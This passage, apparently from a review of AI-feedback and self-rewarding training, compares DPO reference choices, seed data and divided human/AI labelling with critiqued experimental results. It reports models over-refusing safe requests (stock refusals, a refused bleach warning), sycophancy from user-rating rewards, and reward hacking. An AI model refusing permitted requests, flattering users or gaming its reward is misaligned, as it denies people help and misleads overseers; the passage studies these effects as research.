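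Their alternative used the comparisons to correct the training set. Models trained on one half of the data proposed new answers for the other half, the unreliable judge compared these with the existing answers, and the preferred versions replaced up to 15% of the set per round. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch. Its accuracy was 36.5% after one round, 38.5% after three and 37.9% after four. These models were further from the initial fine-tuned model than the DPO models were, but they were more accurate. Distance from the starting model is therefore a poor measure of drift when the starting model has learned mistakes. Replacing answers without comparisons made performance worse, so even the unreliable judgements helped.

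Ye and colleagues also ran a version with people, who had one to two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute to compare two. They collected 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds. DPO with a small β improved quickly and then levelled off, while DPO with a large β improved slowly. As before, repairing the training set worked better. GPT-4o scored the final answers, and the researchers concluded that the comparisons had been fairly easy even for hurried people. The human results therefore support the trade-off less strongly than the mathematics results do. It is also unclear whether the reference model stayed the same between rounds, so the experiment provides evidence about β but not about fixed versus moving references.

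### Penalising distance from two models at once

A developer need not choose between the original model and the latest one. Alami and colleagues split the penalty, giving a share α to the previous model and 1 − α to the base model. They showed that this is equivalent to using a single reference model proportional to

π_previous(y)^α · π_base(y)^(1−α).

In the padded-answer example, this rule behaves like the toy model of human data in the theory section. Let s be the cumulative bonus, the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of a flawed answer. With β = 1 and a one-point error, s(next) = α·s + 1, which settles at 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the probability of a flawed answer never exceeds 0.45. With α = 0.95, it reaches 0.66 after three rounds, just below the 0.69 reached with a fully moving reference, and eventually comes very close to 1.

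This matters because Alami and colleagues reported results only for 0.95. They found that below 0.8 the model stayed too close to the base model and its scores hardly rose from round to round. At 0.95, their charts suggest gains over the unregularised method in some categories, particularly the humanities and science. They used a 2-billion-parameter model and a method called SPIN, in which the preferred answers always come from a fixed dataset and the model supplies only the rejected ones. Because no AI judge chose the preferred answers, this setting had less room for drift than a self-rewarding loop.

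They also varied which earlier models supplied the rejected answers. Average benchmark scores over three rounds were 46.7, 47.2 and 47.6 when the rejected answers came from the two previous models, and 46.6, 46.6 and 46.7 when they came only from the latest. The difference is small, but it is consistent with *TPMM-DPO*, where an average of earlier models worked better as the reference than the latest model alone.

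Keeping the reference fixed does not guarantee steady progress either. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed reference and took the rejected answers from conversations in which real users had shown dissatisfaction. When models were trained on the full set of these conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on a standard benchmark rose from 43.9% after one round to 46.6% after two, but a 14-billion-parameter model's fell from 48.6% to 45.3%.

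### CREAM: trusting only stable judgements

Earlier models can also help show which labels to trust. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) had the current model and its predecessor each rank the same five answers to a prompt. The consistency rate C is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The training loss for each preference pair is then C times the DPO loss for the pair as labelled, plus (1 − C) times the DPO loss for the pair reversed.

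Ordinary DPO pushes two answers apart indefinitely. CREAM stops pushing when the model's implied probability of preferring the chosen answer reaches C. This addresses the problem described above, because CREAM doesn't treat the labels as certain.

The models had about 7 billion parameters and judged answers poorly when prompted for a score, so CREAM ranked answers by how much their probability had increased relative to the initial model. The researchers measured accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks after fine-tuning the models on about 3,400 human-written examples.

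| Method | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 81.0 | 80.7 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| With an added penalty | 81.0 | 81.8 | 48.4 | 48.1 |
| CREAM | 81.7 | 83.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| External reward model | 83.1 | 82.1 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

The difference became much larger in a longer run with Llama-3. After five rounds of preference training, plain self-rewarding had fallen to 68.6, while CREAM was at 82.7. Plain self-rewarding fell even though every run already had DPO's built-in penalty, with β at 0.1. The added penalty in the table is described as a KL term, but it is the squared difference between the two answers' probability ratios, so the table does not show how the standard penalty performs at different strengths.

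The explanation is less secure than the results for two reasons. First, the average consistency between the first two models in the preference rounds is 0.39 in one of the paper's tables and 0.73 in another, for what appears to be the same comparison. The lower figure would mean that training favoured the answers the judge had ranked lower. Second, consistency was mostly close to 0.9 from the next comparison on, so the correction had become weak.

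Successive models can also agree with each other while disagreeing with people. If both overrate padding, C will be high and CREAM will do little to correct the error. CREAM is better suited to pairs of responses so close in quality that their ranking changes almost at random from one model to the next. Correcting only these cases misses much of the possible gain. With Llama-2, CREAM added about one point in two rounds, while an external reward model, helped by the benchmarks' correct answers, added about ten.

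### Old outputs as rejected answers

The temporal method of Wang, Wang and colleagues addresses a different weakness of self-rewarding training. As the model improves, its best and worst answers become more alike, so DPO has less to learn from. When Wang and colleagues ran standard self-rewarding training, the score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine. They proved that DPO's training signal vanishes as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge.

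Their remedy takes the rejected answer from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. The preferred answer comes from the current model or from a temporary successor that they train in the same round. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for standard self-rewarding with similar compute. Most of the gain came from the initial model's rejected answers, since using them alone gave 29.1% after four rounds. On the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the full method did only slightly better, 33.7% to 32.9%.

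In this method, which the researchers call "anchored rejection", the initial model's outputs serve as examples to avoid, and the DPO reference still moves each round. The pairs therefore keep pushing the model away from its starting point, whereas a fixed reference would anchor it there. Roe and colleagues paired answers in a similar way in the DPO runs where their implanted trait often grew. A stronger training signal helps if the judge is right and does more harm if the judge is wrong. GPT-4o judged the benchmarks in the temporal experiments, so it is unclear whether people would have seen the same improvement.

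### Buying time for human checks

A penalty adds no human judgement, and it also preserves the starting model's errors. Suppose the correct answer to a question has a reference probability of 0.01, and an accurate judge scores it one point higher than the alternatives. With β = 1, its probability rises only to 0.027, and it would need a lead of 4.6 points to reach one half. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, a strong penalty preserved errors that the starting model had learned.

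Defenders of penalties can argue that slowing the damage is useful if people check the model before it goes far. With a reference that resets every round, a flaw that starts at 10% passes 50% in round three when β = 1 and in round eleven when β = 5. Those eight extra rounds help only if someone checks the model during them, and good changes slow down by the same factor. The argument is strongest for a model that already behaves well but whose judge may be unreliable, and weak for a model that still has a lot to learn.

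How people can correct a flaw also depends on the reference. Suppose they notice the padded answers after three rounds and remove the judge's mistaken bonus. With a fixed reference, the target probability of a padded answer returns to the original 0.10 in the next round. With a moving reference, it stays at 0.69, because answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the latest model. To reduce it, people have to supply labels that count against padding, or the developer has to go back to an earlier reference model.

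## Experiments on human seed data

When no humans supply labels during the loop, human judgement enters mainly through the seed data. Experiments show fairly clearly what a model learns from seed data before the first round, but there is much less evidence on how long the data's influence lasts.

### The seed of a self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, on two sets of seed data. Both came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked answers. They used 3,200 English prompts with top-ranked human answers to train the model to follow instructions, and 1,630 judging examples to train it to score an answer out of five for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

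Open Assistant has human rankings of answers but no written reasons for them, so the researchers had a copy of the model, already trained on the 3,200 examples, write the reasons. For prompts with several ranked answers, the model explained and scored each answer. The researchers kept the results only if the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also discarded some examples with a score of 4, because the model gave that score most often. The human rankings therefore only determined which of the model's own explanations and scores were kept. This filter cannot correct the model on answers that it always misranks, because those examples never pass.

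The model then went through two rounds of DPO, on 3,964 and then 6,942 preference pairs that it had labelled itself. After each stage, the researchers compared the model's scores with held-out human rankings.

| Training so far | Pairs ordered as people ordered them | Whole ranking correct | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 human answers | 65.1% | 10.1% | 0.253 |
| Plus 1,630 judging examples | 78.7% | 13.1% | 0.279 |
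| Plus first self-rewarding round | 80.4% | 14.3% | 0.331 |
| Plus second self-rewarding round | 81.7% | 14.3% | 0.349 |

The judging examples account for 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained in pairwise accuracy, and they took effect before the model had labelled any training pairs. The human rankings therefore supplied most of the gain on the measure people usually quote, but only about a quarter of the gain in rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Tied scores may explain part of the difference, since a judge that marks out of five will often give two answers the same score, and the two measures can treat ties differently.

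The later gains in pairwise accuracy are also small for a test of this size. Each of the 541 test examples is one scored answer, and prompts had 2.85 ranked answers on average, so the test covers about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs. This gives each accuracy figure a standard error of nearly two points. Chance could explain the later gains of 1.7 and 1.3 points, but not the earlier gain of 13.6. The later rise also doesn't appear in every such loop. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the ordinary self-rewarding judge finished slightly below where it started.

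The test rankings came from the same collection as the training rankings. They show that the judge learned how Open Assistant's contributors rank human-written answers, but not whether it can rank the answers it has to judge in the loop, which the model itself writes after two rounds of DPO. By then the model's answers were more than twice as long as before, although the researchers, in their own blind comparisons, agreed with GPT-4 that the answers had improved.

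To see what the judging examples contributed, the researchers repeated the experiment without them. The model then often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4, so they rarely differed enough to form a preference pair. The two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs from the same number of new prompts as the main run, which was 14% and 6% of the main run's totals. The resulting models were better than the starting model but much worse than those trained with the full method.

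The ablation does not prove that a loop needs human rankings, because it changed the number of pairs as well as their quality. Perhaps the judge mainly needed training examples that covered the whole scale. Training it on judging examples with well-spread scores and no human check would have tested that. The wording of the scoring instructions mattered even more than the seed. With alternative instructions, the model trained on the 3,200 answers got 26.6% of pairs right instead of 65.1%.

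The loop also relied on two other models. Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts, and *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists 1.4 million annotated examples for that model. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive versions so that the researchers could decide when to stop each round. The result therefore depends on more human data than the 4,830 seed examples.

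### Topics missing from the seed

Llama 2-Chat wrote each new prompt after seeing eight examples, six of them from the human seed. The new prompts closely resembled the seed prompts when the researchers mapped both by meaning. The seed therefore influences every later round of the loop, and a topic that is rare in the seed will tend to stay rare.

Yuan and colleagues say this probably explains the weak gains in mathematics. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten, the two self-rewarding rounds raised the average score for mathematics, coding and reasoning from 3.83 to 4.17. The average for the other categories rose more, from 8.55 to 9.10, despite having much less room to rise. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

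The researchers did not test the explanation by adding mathematics prompts to the seed. The judge may instead have been unable to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, in which case more prompts would have produced more bad labels. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. To address this, it starts from seed data divided into reasoning steps and has the model judge each step. Because this changes both the seed data and the judging method, the results cannot show which one caused the poor performance.

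### Small seeds for large training sets

Researchers were growing training sets from a few human examples before self-rewarding training. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (*Self-Instruct*, 2022) wrote 175 tasks with help from their labmates and used GPT-3 to generate 52,445 instructions from them, about 300 per human task. Each prompt included six human-written tasks and two generated ones, so the human share of the examples stayed at three-quarters as the pool grew, much as replay maintains the human share of training data.

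Simple rules, rather than an AI judge, filtered the results by removing instructions that were too similar to existing ones or obviously malformed. When one of the researchers checked 200 of the remaining items, 92% described a valid task but only 58% had an acceptable answer, and 54% were sound in every respect. After training on the filtered data, GPT-3 still raised its score for word overlap with reference answers on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on human-annotated data. GPT-3 seems to have learned from the 175 tasks what following an instruction looks like, and even partly wrong answers could convey that. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts from the same tasks with Llama 2 and Mistral models.

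Li and colleagues used the same kind of seed as Yuan and colleagues, 3,200 top-ranked Open Assistant examples, but had the model write the instructions instead of the answers. They trained one copy of the model on the seed to guess which instruction a text would answer, and applied it to 502,000 passages from the web. Another copy, trained on the seed to answer instructions, scored each pairing of instruction and passage out of five. They added the best pairings to the seed and used both to train a better scorer, which then rescored all the pairings. Of these, 41,821 passed the strictest threshold.

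In Li and colleagues' ablation, training on unscored pairings did not help, however many there were. Training on the selected pairings without the seed helped, and more pairings helped more, but this did no better than adding more seed data. Combining the seed and the selected pairings did much better than using either alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the seed showed the model how an assistant answers while the web text added variety. With GPT-4 as the judge, their 65-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 83.7% of prompts, compared with 71.8% for a model of the same size trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples.

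The comparison correctly lists 3,000 annotated examples for the method, but it doesn't mention that people also wrote nearly all of the web passages, which probably matters. Yuan and colleagues tried a similar approach with answers that their model had written. They added 11,254 of these answers to the seed, all of which the model had scored five out of five. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the model trained on the seed alone and lost 30%. The two experiments used different models and tests, but their results fit the idea that imitation helps when the selected text contains something the model could not already produce.

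### Fifteen per cent of the labels

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim for a small seed of preference labels. It reports that a reward model trained on 15% of a dataset's human labels can label the rest itself and end up about as accurate as one trained on all the human labels.

The method selects labels by the reward model's confidence. For each question with two answers, the model estimates the probability that each answer is good. The method first selects pairs with one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few pairs meet that test, it selects pairs whose probabilities differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers seem good or both seem bad. For example, answers with probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42 pass the first test, while answers with 0.90 and 0.55 pass only the second. The method then retrains the reward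 model on these and earlier pairs, and repeats the process until too few pairs pass either test. The thresholds are fairly loose, but stricter settings worked less consistently.

They tested three models on four datasets: HH-RLHF (human preferences between assistant replies), Summarize (human preferences between summaries), StackOverflow (programming answers ranked by user votes), and UltraFeedback (labels from GPT-4). The results for Llama-3 8B were typical.

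| Dataset | 15% of labels | After self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Summarize | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| StackOverflow | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |

Self-labelling added an average of 7.9 points across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and scored an average of 0.3 points lower than training on every label. It scored higher than training on every label in five of the twelve.

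The real share of human judgement was higher than 15%, though. Before training any reward model, the researchers fine-tuned the language model on the preferred answers from a separate 30% of each dataset. They took the 15% from the 65% reserved for reward modelling, so it was about a tenth of the whole. In total, about 40% of the dataset contributed a human preference in some form, against 95% in the comparison run. On the part of HH-RLHF that they used, the 15% was still around 11,500 labelled comparisons.

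The starting reward model may also have been undertrained, since it was only 57% accurate after training on thousands of comparisons. Huang and colleagues do not report a run that trained for longer on the same labels, so it is hard to say how much of the 11.7-point gain on HH-RLHF required self-labelling. Their results also do not match their proof that accuracy never falls from round to round, because the second round lowered accuracy for Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback.

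The paper's most useful result for deciding how much to label is a comparison on HH-RLHF that varied the seed data but kept the method the same. With 60% of the human labels, the method reached 71.8%, which was better than training on all the human labels and 3.3 points higher than using the method with 15%. When GPT-4o labelled the 15% instead of people, the result was 67.6%, only 0.9 points below the human version. Using four times as many labels therefore made more difference than having people supply them. However, both 15% versions used a model already fine-tuned on human-preferred answers, so neither was free of human data.

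These experiments don't test drift in the language model, because the answers came from fixed datasets and the language model was trained only after the reward model had finished training. Huang and colleagues leave for future work a loop in which the language model keeps writing new answers. In such a loop, the filter would keep any mistaken label that the reward model was confident about.

### Examples in the prompt

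In every round of *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), the model answers new questions with a few human examples of good answers in its prompt, then trains to give the same responses without them. No judge scores the answers, so the examples and a list of 16 human-written principles are the only guidance. The researchers describe the examples as the only fresh data in the loop.

The researchers began with five fixed examples, two of which were polite refusals. After three rounds of 2,500 questions each, 60.4% of the responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model were stock phrases about what an AI language model cannot do. The researchers then built a pool of 48 examples that were more informative, five of them refusals, and drew four at random for each batch. People and ChatGPT each drafted about half of the pool, and people revised all of it. With the new pool, the share of refusals after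 three rounds was 23.4%.

The researchers attribute the improvement to greater diversity. But the share of refusals among the examples also fell from 40% to about 10%, which alone could account for much of the change. In both versions, the model refused more often than its examples did, by a factor of 1.5 with the small set and 2.2 with the large one, so the larger set did not stop the loop from exaggerating a pattern in its seed data.

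The human seed data did not prevent a later decline either. Performance improved for three to five rounds, but by rounds five to seven the written answers had become shorter and worse. Multiple-choice scores held up better. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 0.408 after one round, 0.455 after five and 0.448 after seven. On a broader test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the scores after the same rounds were 0.705, 0.671 and 0.679. Giving the model its easiest questions first, which needs no additional human data, raised the broader test's scores to 0.715 after five rounds and 0.710 after seven. The researchers also used a jump in the probability that the model would end its answer immediately as a signal to stop training.

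### Replacing human examples until few remain

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced human training examples with synthetic ones while keeping the total number of examples fixed. They used four datasets for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. They generated the synthetic examples with GPT-3.5 and trained Llama-3 8B on the mixture.

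On almost all of the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did much more. In a training set of 5,000 examples, including 125 written by people reliably beat including none. The pattern held with other models and in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian. Ashok and May also checked whether human examples helped only because people with the same habits of phrasing wrote the test. They trained on some of the claim-checking datasets and tested on another, and a larger synthetic share still reduced accuracy.

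They also estimated how many synthetic examples would match the benefit of 200 human ones. On WANLI, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, the average was about 17,700. At that rate, human examples are the better purchase if each costs less than about 88 times as much as a synthetic one. But the rate varies widely. On FEVER, a dataset for checking facts against Wikipedia, the median was only 237, so a human example was worth about as much as a synthetic one.

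These models were trained once, on tasks with fairly definite answers, so the 125 examples don't indicate how many a self-feedback loop needs. The synthetic examples also had human guidance, because GPT-3.5 was given human-written examples when it produced them. In a self-feedback loop, too, the first few human examples probably help far more than the same number added to a large human set. The flat part of the curve therefore doesn't show that a developer with no human data can do without it.

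### Recent tests of seed size and quality

Researchers have only begun to vary the seed data while keeping the rest of the training loop the same. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), developers of existing self-play systems treat seed data as a fixed starting point and do not analyse how its structure spreads through later rounds.

*DataEvolver* (2026) describes an automatic system for preparing training data, in which a few seed examples specify the required format and quality. The researchers cut the seeds from 20 to 5, with the same model and training budget. Performance dropped moderately on some tasks, but the system still beat ordinary fine-tuning on six of seven benchmarks. Very few seeds are evidently enough to specify a format, but the experiment did not test whether a judge stays accurate.

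*Better, Faster* (2026) compares seeds for self-improvement on medical questions, and their quality seems to matter more than their number. After seeing three examples, a 3-billion-parameter model could write its own seed solutions and improve by training on its output, but it did better with seed solutions from a stronger model. Models wrote all of these seeds, so the experiment shows that a better teacher helps, but not whether the teacher has to be human.

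*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) kept the labels on a small part of UltraFeedback and compared two ways of choosing that part. Choosing prompts that differed as much as possible reduced the variation between runs by about 40% compared with choosing at random, though the choice made little difference for Mistral-7B. Because UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, this too is only indirect evidence about human seeds.

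None of these studies varies the number of human labels in a loop where the model judges its own new answers. Huang and colleagues come closest by comparing 15% and 60%, but the answers in their comparison never changed. The table therefore compares designs that differ in much more than seed size.

| Design | Human items | What they taught | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | What a task and its answer look like | 52,445 instructions; 54% of a sample fully valid |
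| Instruction backtranslation (Li and colleagues) | 3,200 answers, plus web text | How an assistant answers, and which texts suit an instruction | 83.7% win rate, against 71.8% with 9,000 human examples alone |
| Self-rewarding training (Yuan and colleagues) | 3,200 answers and 1,630 judging examples | Answering and scoring | Judge accuracy 65.1% to 78.7% from the seed, then 81.7% after two rounds |
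| Self-evolved reward model (Huang and colleagues) | About 11,500 comparisons on HH-RLHF, plus preferred answers | Which of two answers people prefer | 68.6%, against 70.5% with all labels |
| *Step-On-Feet Tuning* | 48 examples, about half drafted by ChatGPT | Style and content of answers | Gains for three to five rounds, then decline |
| Synthetic replacement (Ashok and May) | 125 of 5,000 examples | The task itself | Reliably better than none, in a single training run |

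## Experiments that keep human labels for some objectives and use AI labels for others

Developers can divide the labelling by objective, with people judging one quality, usually helpfulness, and a model judging another, usually harmlessness. This often keeps far more human data in training than a seed set, which people provide before the loop starts. But the human labels cover only one quality, so they limit drift on the other only if the two are connected.

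### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced this division of labour. Anthropic's earlier assistants had learned both qualities from human labels. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful questions, and the assistants often refused to discuss anything controversial. Bai and colleagues kept the human labels for helpfulness and replaced the ones for harmlessness, in five steps:

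1. They trained an assistant on human comparisons of helpfulness alone.
2. This assistant answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each answer in the light of a written principle, drawn at random from a set of 16, and revised it. It repeated this four times per prompt.
3. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers from the first assistant.
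4. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate model judged which was less harmful, again guided by a random principle. Its probability for each option became the label.
5. They trained one reward model on these AI labels and the human helpfulness labels together, then used reinforcement learning to raise the fine-tuned model's score.

The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness. People supplied 43% of all the comparisons, but none of the harmlessness comparisons. They also wrote the principles and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, while a model wrote the other 140,335.

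Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 judgements of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness, which Bai and colleagues converted into Elo scores and present only as charts. On the Elo scale, also used in chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The models trained with AI labels for harmlessness scored clearly higher on harmlessness than the models trained on human labels for both qualities, with little loss of helpfulness.

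This comparison was somewhat biased against the models trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless. The people who had labelled the training data had no such instruction, and their labels probably rewarded the evasiveness that the test crowdworkers were told to mark down. New human labels collected under the test's instruction might have closed some of the gap.

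The AI-labelled objective also drifted. With too much training, the models became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurances that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for". The human helpfulness labels were in the reward model throughout and did not prevent this. The researchers got better results by rewording the principles, averaging over several of them and making the AI labels less confident, all of which changed the AI side of the data. The drift happened within a single round of AI labels, collected before reinforcement learning began.

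### Rule-Based Rewards

A single reward model hides the balance between the two kinds of label. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, kept them in separate scores. In their method, developed at OpenAI, a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness gives an answer its basic score. A language model then grades the answer against short statements, for instance that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. For prompt p and answer c, the total is

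R_total(p, c) = R_human(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c).

Most φ terms give the grader's probability that a single statement is true. The other five combine several statements into broader classes, such as an ideal answer or one with disallowed content. N is between 18 and 23, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse outright or decline with sympathy.

The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand as a gold set and used it to refine the grader's instructions. They fitted the weights w without human labels, on about 6,700 prompts with four synthetic answers each. For a request the model should refuse, the four were one good refusal, two clumsy ones and one containing the forbidden content. For each pair of better and worse answers, the fitting reduces

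max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)),

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by a full point.

For comparison, the researchers trained one model on helpfulness labels alone and another on human labels for both helpfulness and safety. Team members then judged the answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Labels used | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
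|---|---|---|---|
| Human, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human, both objectives | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Human helpfulness, AI-graded rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. A developer who worries more about unsafe answers would rank the models differently. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, three automated graders found unsafe content in 4% to 5% of the rule-trained model's answers, compared with 0.2% to 1.2% for the model with human safety labels. The F1 advantage over the helpfulness-only model is also small, because only 70 of the 353 prompts in the human evaluation called for an outright refusal. On the 790 unsafe prompts, the helpfulness-only model did much worse than either of the others.

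### When one score outweighs the other

Suppose someone asks what to keep away from a wool jumper. A good answer warns against bleach and adds that mixing bleach with ammonia produces toxic gas. The AI grader misclassifies this warning as instructions. The alternative response is a polite refusal, and unsafe content has a weight of −2.

| Answer | Human-trained helpfulness score | AI's probability of unsafe content | Penalty | Total |
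|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.0 | 0.90 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Training now favours the refusal, although the human-trained helpfulness score correctly puts the warning 1.5 points ahead. An accurate grader might have given the warning a probability of 0.05, for a total score of 1.9. With the grader's mistake, the refusal wins whenever the weight is more negative than about −1.7. More helpfulness labels would not fix this, because the helpfulness score is already right. If the developer resets the reference model every round, with β = 1 and the same scores, ten rounds multiply the odds of the refusal by about 20.

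Mu and colleagues saw similar effects when they varied the grader. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements in the gold set correctly, and the smallest judged 44% correctly. On requests that the model should answer, the reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one 1.5% of the time with the largest grader and 33% of the time with the smallest. Models trained with weaker graders refused more safe requests, even though the total reward still included the human-trained score.

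The results also depended on the weights. With simple hand-set weights, 96.2% of answers were free of unsafe content and the model answered 90.3% of safe requests. Multiplying those weights by ten raised the first figure to 98.6% and lowered the second to 87.7%. With fitted weights, the figures were 94.5% and 93.7%.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats grading errors as less of a problem, and the rest of its title claims that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. That is more plausible for random errors than for systematic ones, such as mistaking every safety warning for instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates grading mistakes from flaws in the list of criteria. This distinction is useful here because even a perfect grader cannot reward a quality that the list leaves out.

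Developers can also multiply the scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward is

r = h · s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. This prevents a model from making up for a clear violation by being very useful, but it also means that no helpfulness score can rescue a good answer that the safety grader wrongly gives a zero.

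In a controlled comparison, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues found that a model trained this way was more helpful than one trained to refuse, and safer on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. They did not compare multiplying the scores with adding them. They also do not specify in their description of the method whether people or models labelled the data behind each score, so the result is about combining scores rather than about human labels.

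Human ratings can also cause this imbalance. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The ratings measured whether users liked an answer, which is not the same as whether it served them well.

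### Checkable answers in place of human labels

Many designs from 2025 and 2026 compute part of the reward with a program that checks answers. In mathematics, for example, the program can compare the final answer with a known solution. Correctness then needs no human labels, and preference labels or AI grading are left for qualities such as tone.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-documented large example. The Chinese developer DeepSeek first trained the model on reasoning problems with rule-checked rewards. A later stage of reinforcement learning kept these rewards and added scores from preference reward models for general requests. The researchers used the preference scores only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them risked reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, they used human-annotated examples and only brief reinforcement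 learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B were trained in a similar way.

In that final stage, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Adding the preference scores evidently did not damage mathematics, the checked skill. But a model judged the AlpacaEval responses, and no matching run left out the preference scores or used them for many more steps. The developers kept this training short as a precaution, and it is unclear how much drift that prevented.

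In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) added two checks to an existing preference reward model. One looks for factual differences between two answers and gathers evidence about them. The other writes and runs a short program to test requirements such as a word limit. The total score is the preference score plus the score from each relevant check, each weighted 1.0. With GPT-4o mini running the checks, accuracy at picking the better answer averaged 72.5% across three tests, compared with 56.5% for the preference model alone.

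In Peng and colleagues' ablation, removing the factual check lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 73.1% to 54.0%, and removing the check on requirements lowered accuracy on another from 75.5% to 60.4%. Each check therefore corrected a particular weakness of the preference score. Even with equal weights, however, a check can have more influence than the preference score. If preference scores usually differ by 0.1 and a check gives either 0 or 1, the check will decide almost every case where it scores the answers differently. The checks also depend partly on AI judgement, since a language model writes the test program and assesses the factual evidence.

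More recent work often pairs checked answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI grader marks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents rubrics as a middle ground between a simple right-or-wrong check and a preference label. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which checked rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone. *V-Rubrics* (2026) applies the combination to questions about images and removes the credit if the grader confirms a listed error. The grader sees the answer and the criterion but not the image, so its judgment of what the image shows can only be as good as the criterion.

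Rubrics can be useful even when the reward doesn't include checked answers. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model improved at reasoning when its only reward came from criteria it had proposed itself. With random scores it did not improve, and its performance sometimes dropped suddenly, so the model's criteria evidently contained information about good reasoning. This result is encouraging for tasks whose results researchers can check afterwards, but it is weaker support for letting a model define harmlessness.

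### The case for dividing the labels

Using AI labels for harmlessness means fewer people have to read harmful answers. In Constitutional AI, people labelled none of these answers for training, though crowdworkers still judged harmlessness in the final test. Bai and colleagues also hoped their method might end the need for people to trick models into harmful replies, which is unpleasant work. Their own experiment still depended on that work, because people had written tens of thousands of its prompts.

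Human safety labels can also contain errors that are slow to find and fix. Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. A more serious problem appeared only after a full training run, when the model refused every safe request in the test. The annotators had followed their instructions, but too few of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal as the worse answer. These safety labels were only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers had to add refusals by hand before using the model as their human-label baseline. With an AI grader, they could have changed its instructions and rescored everything at once.

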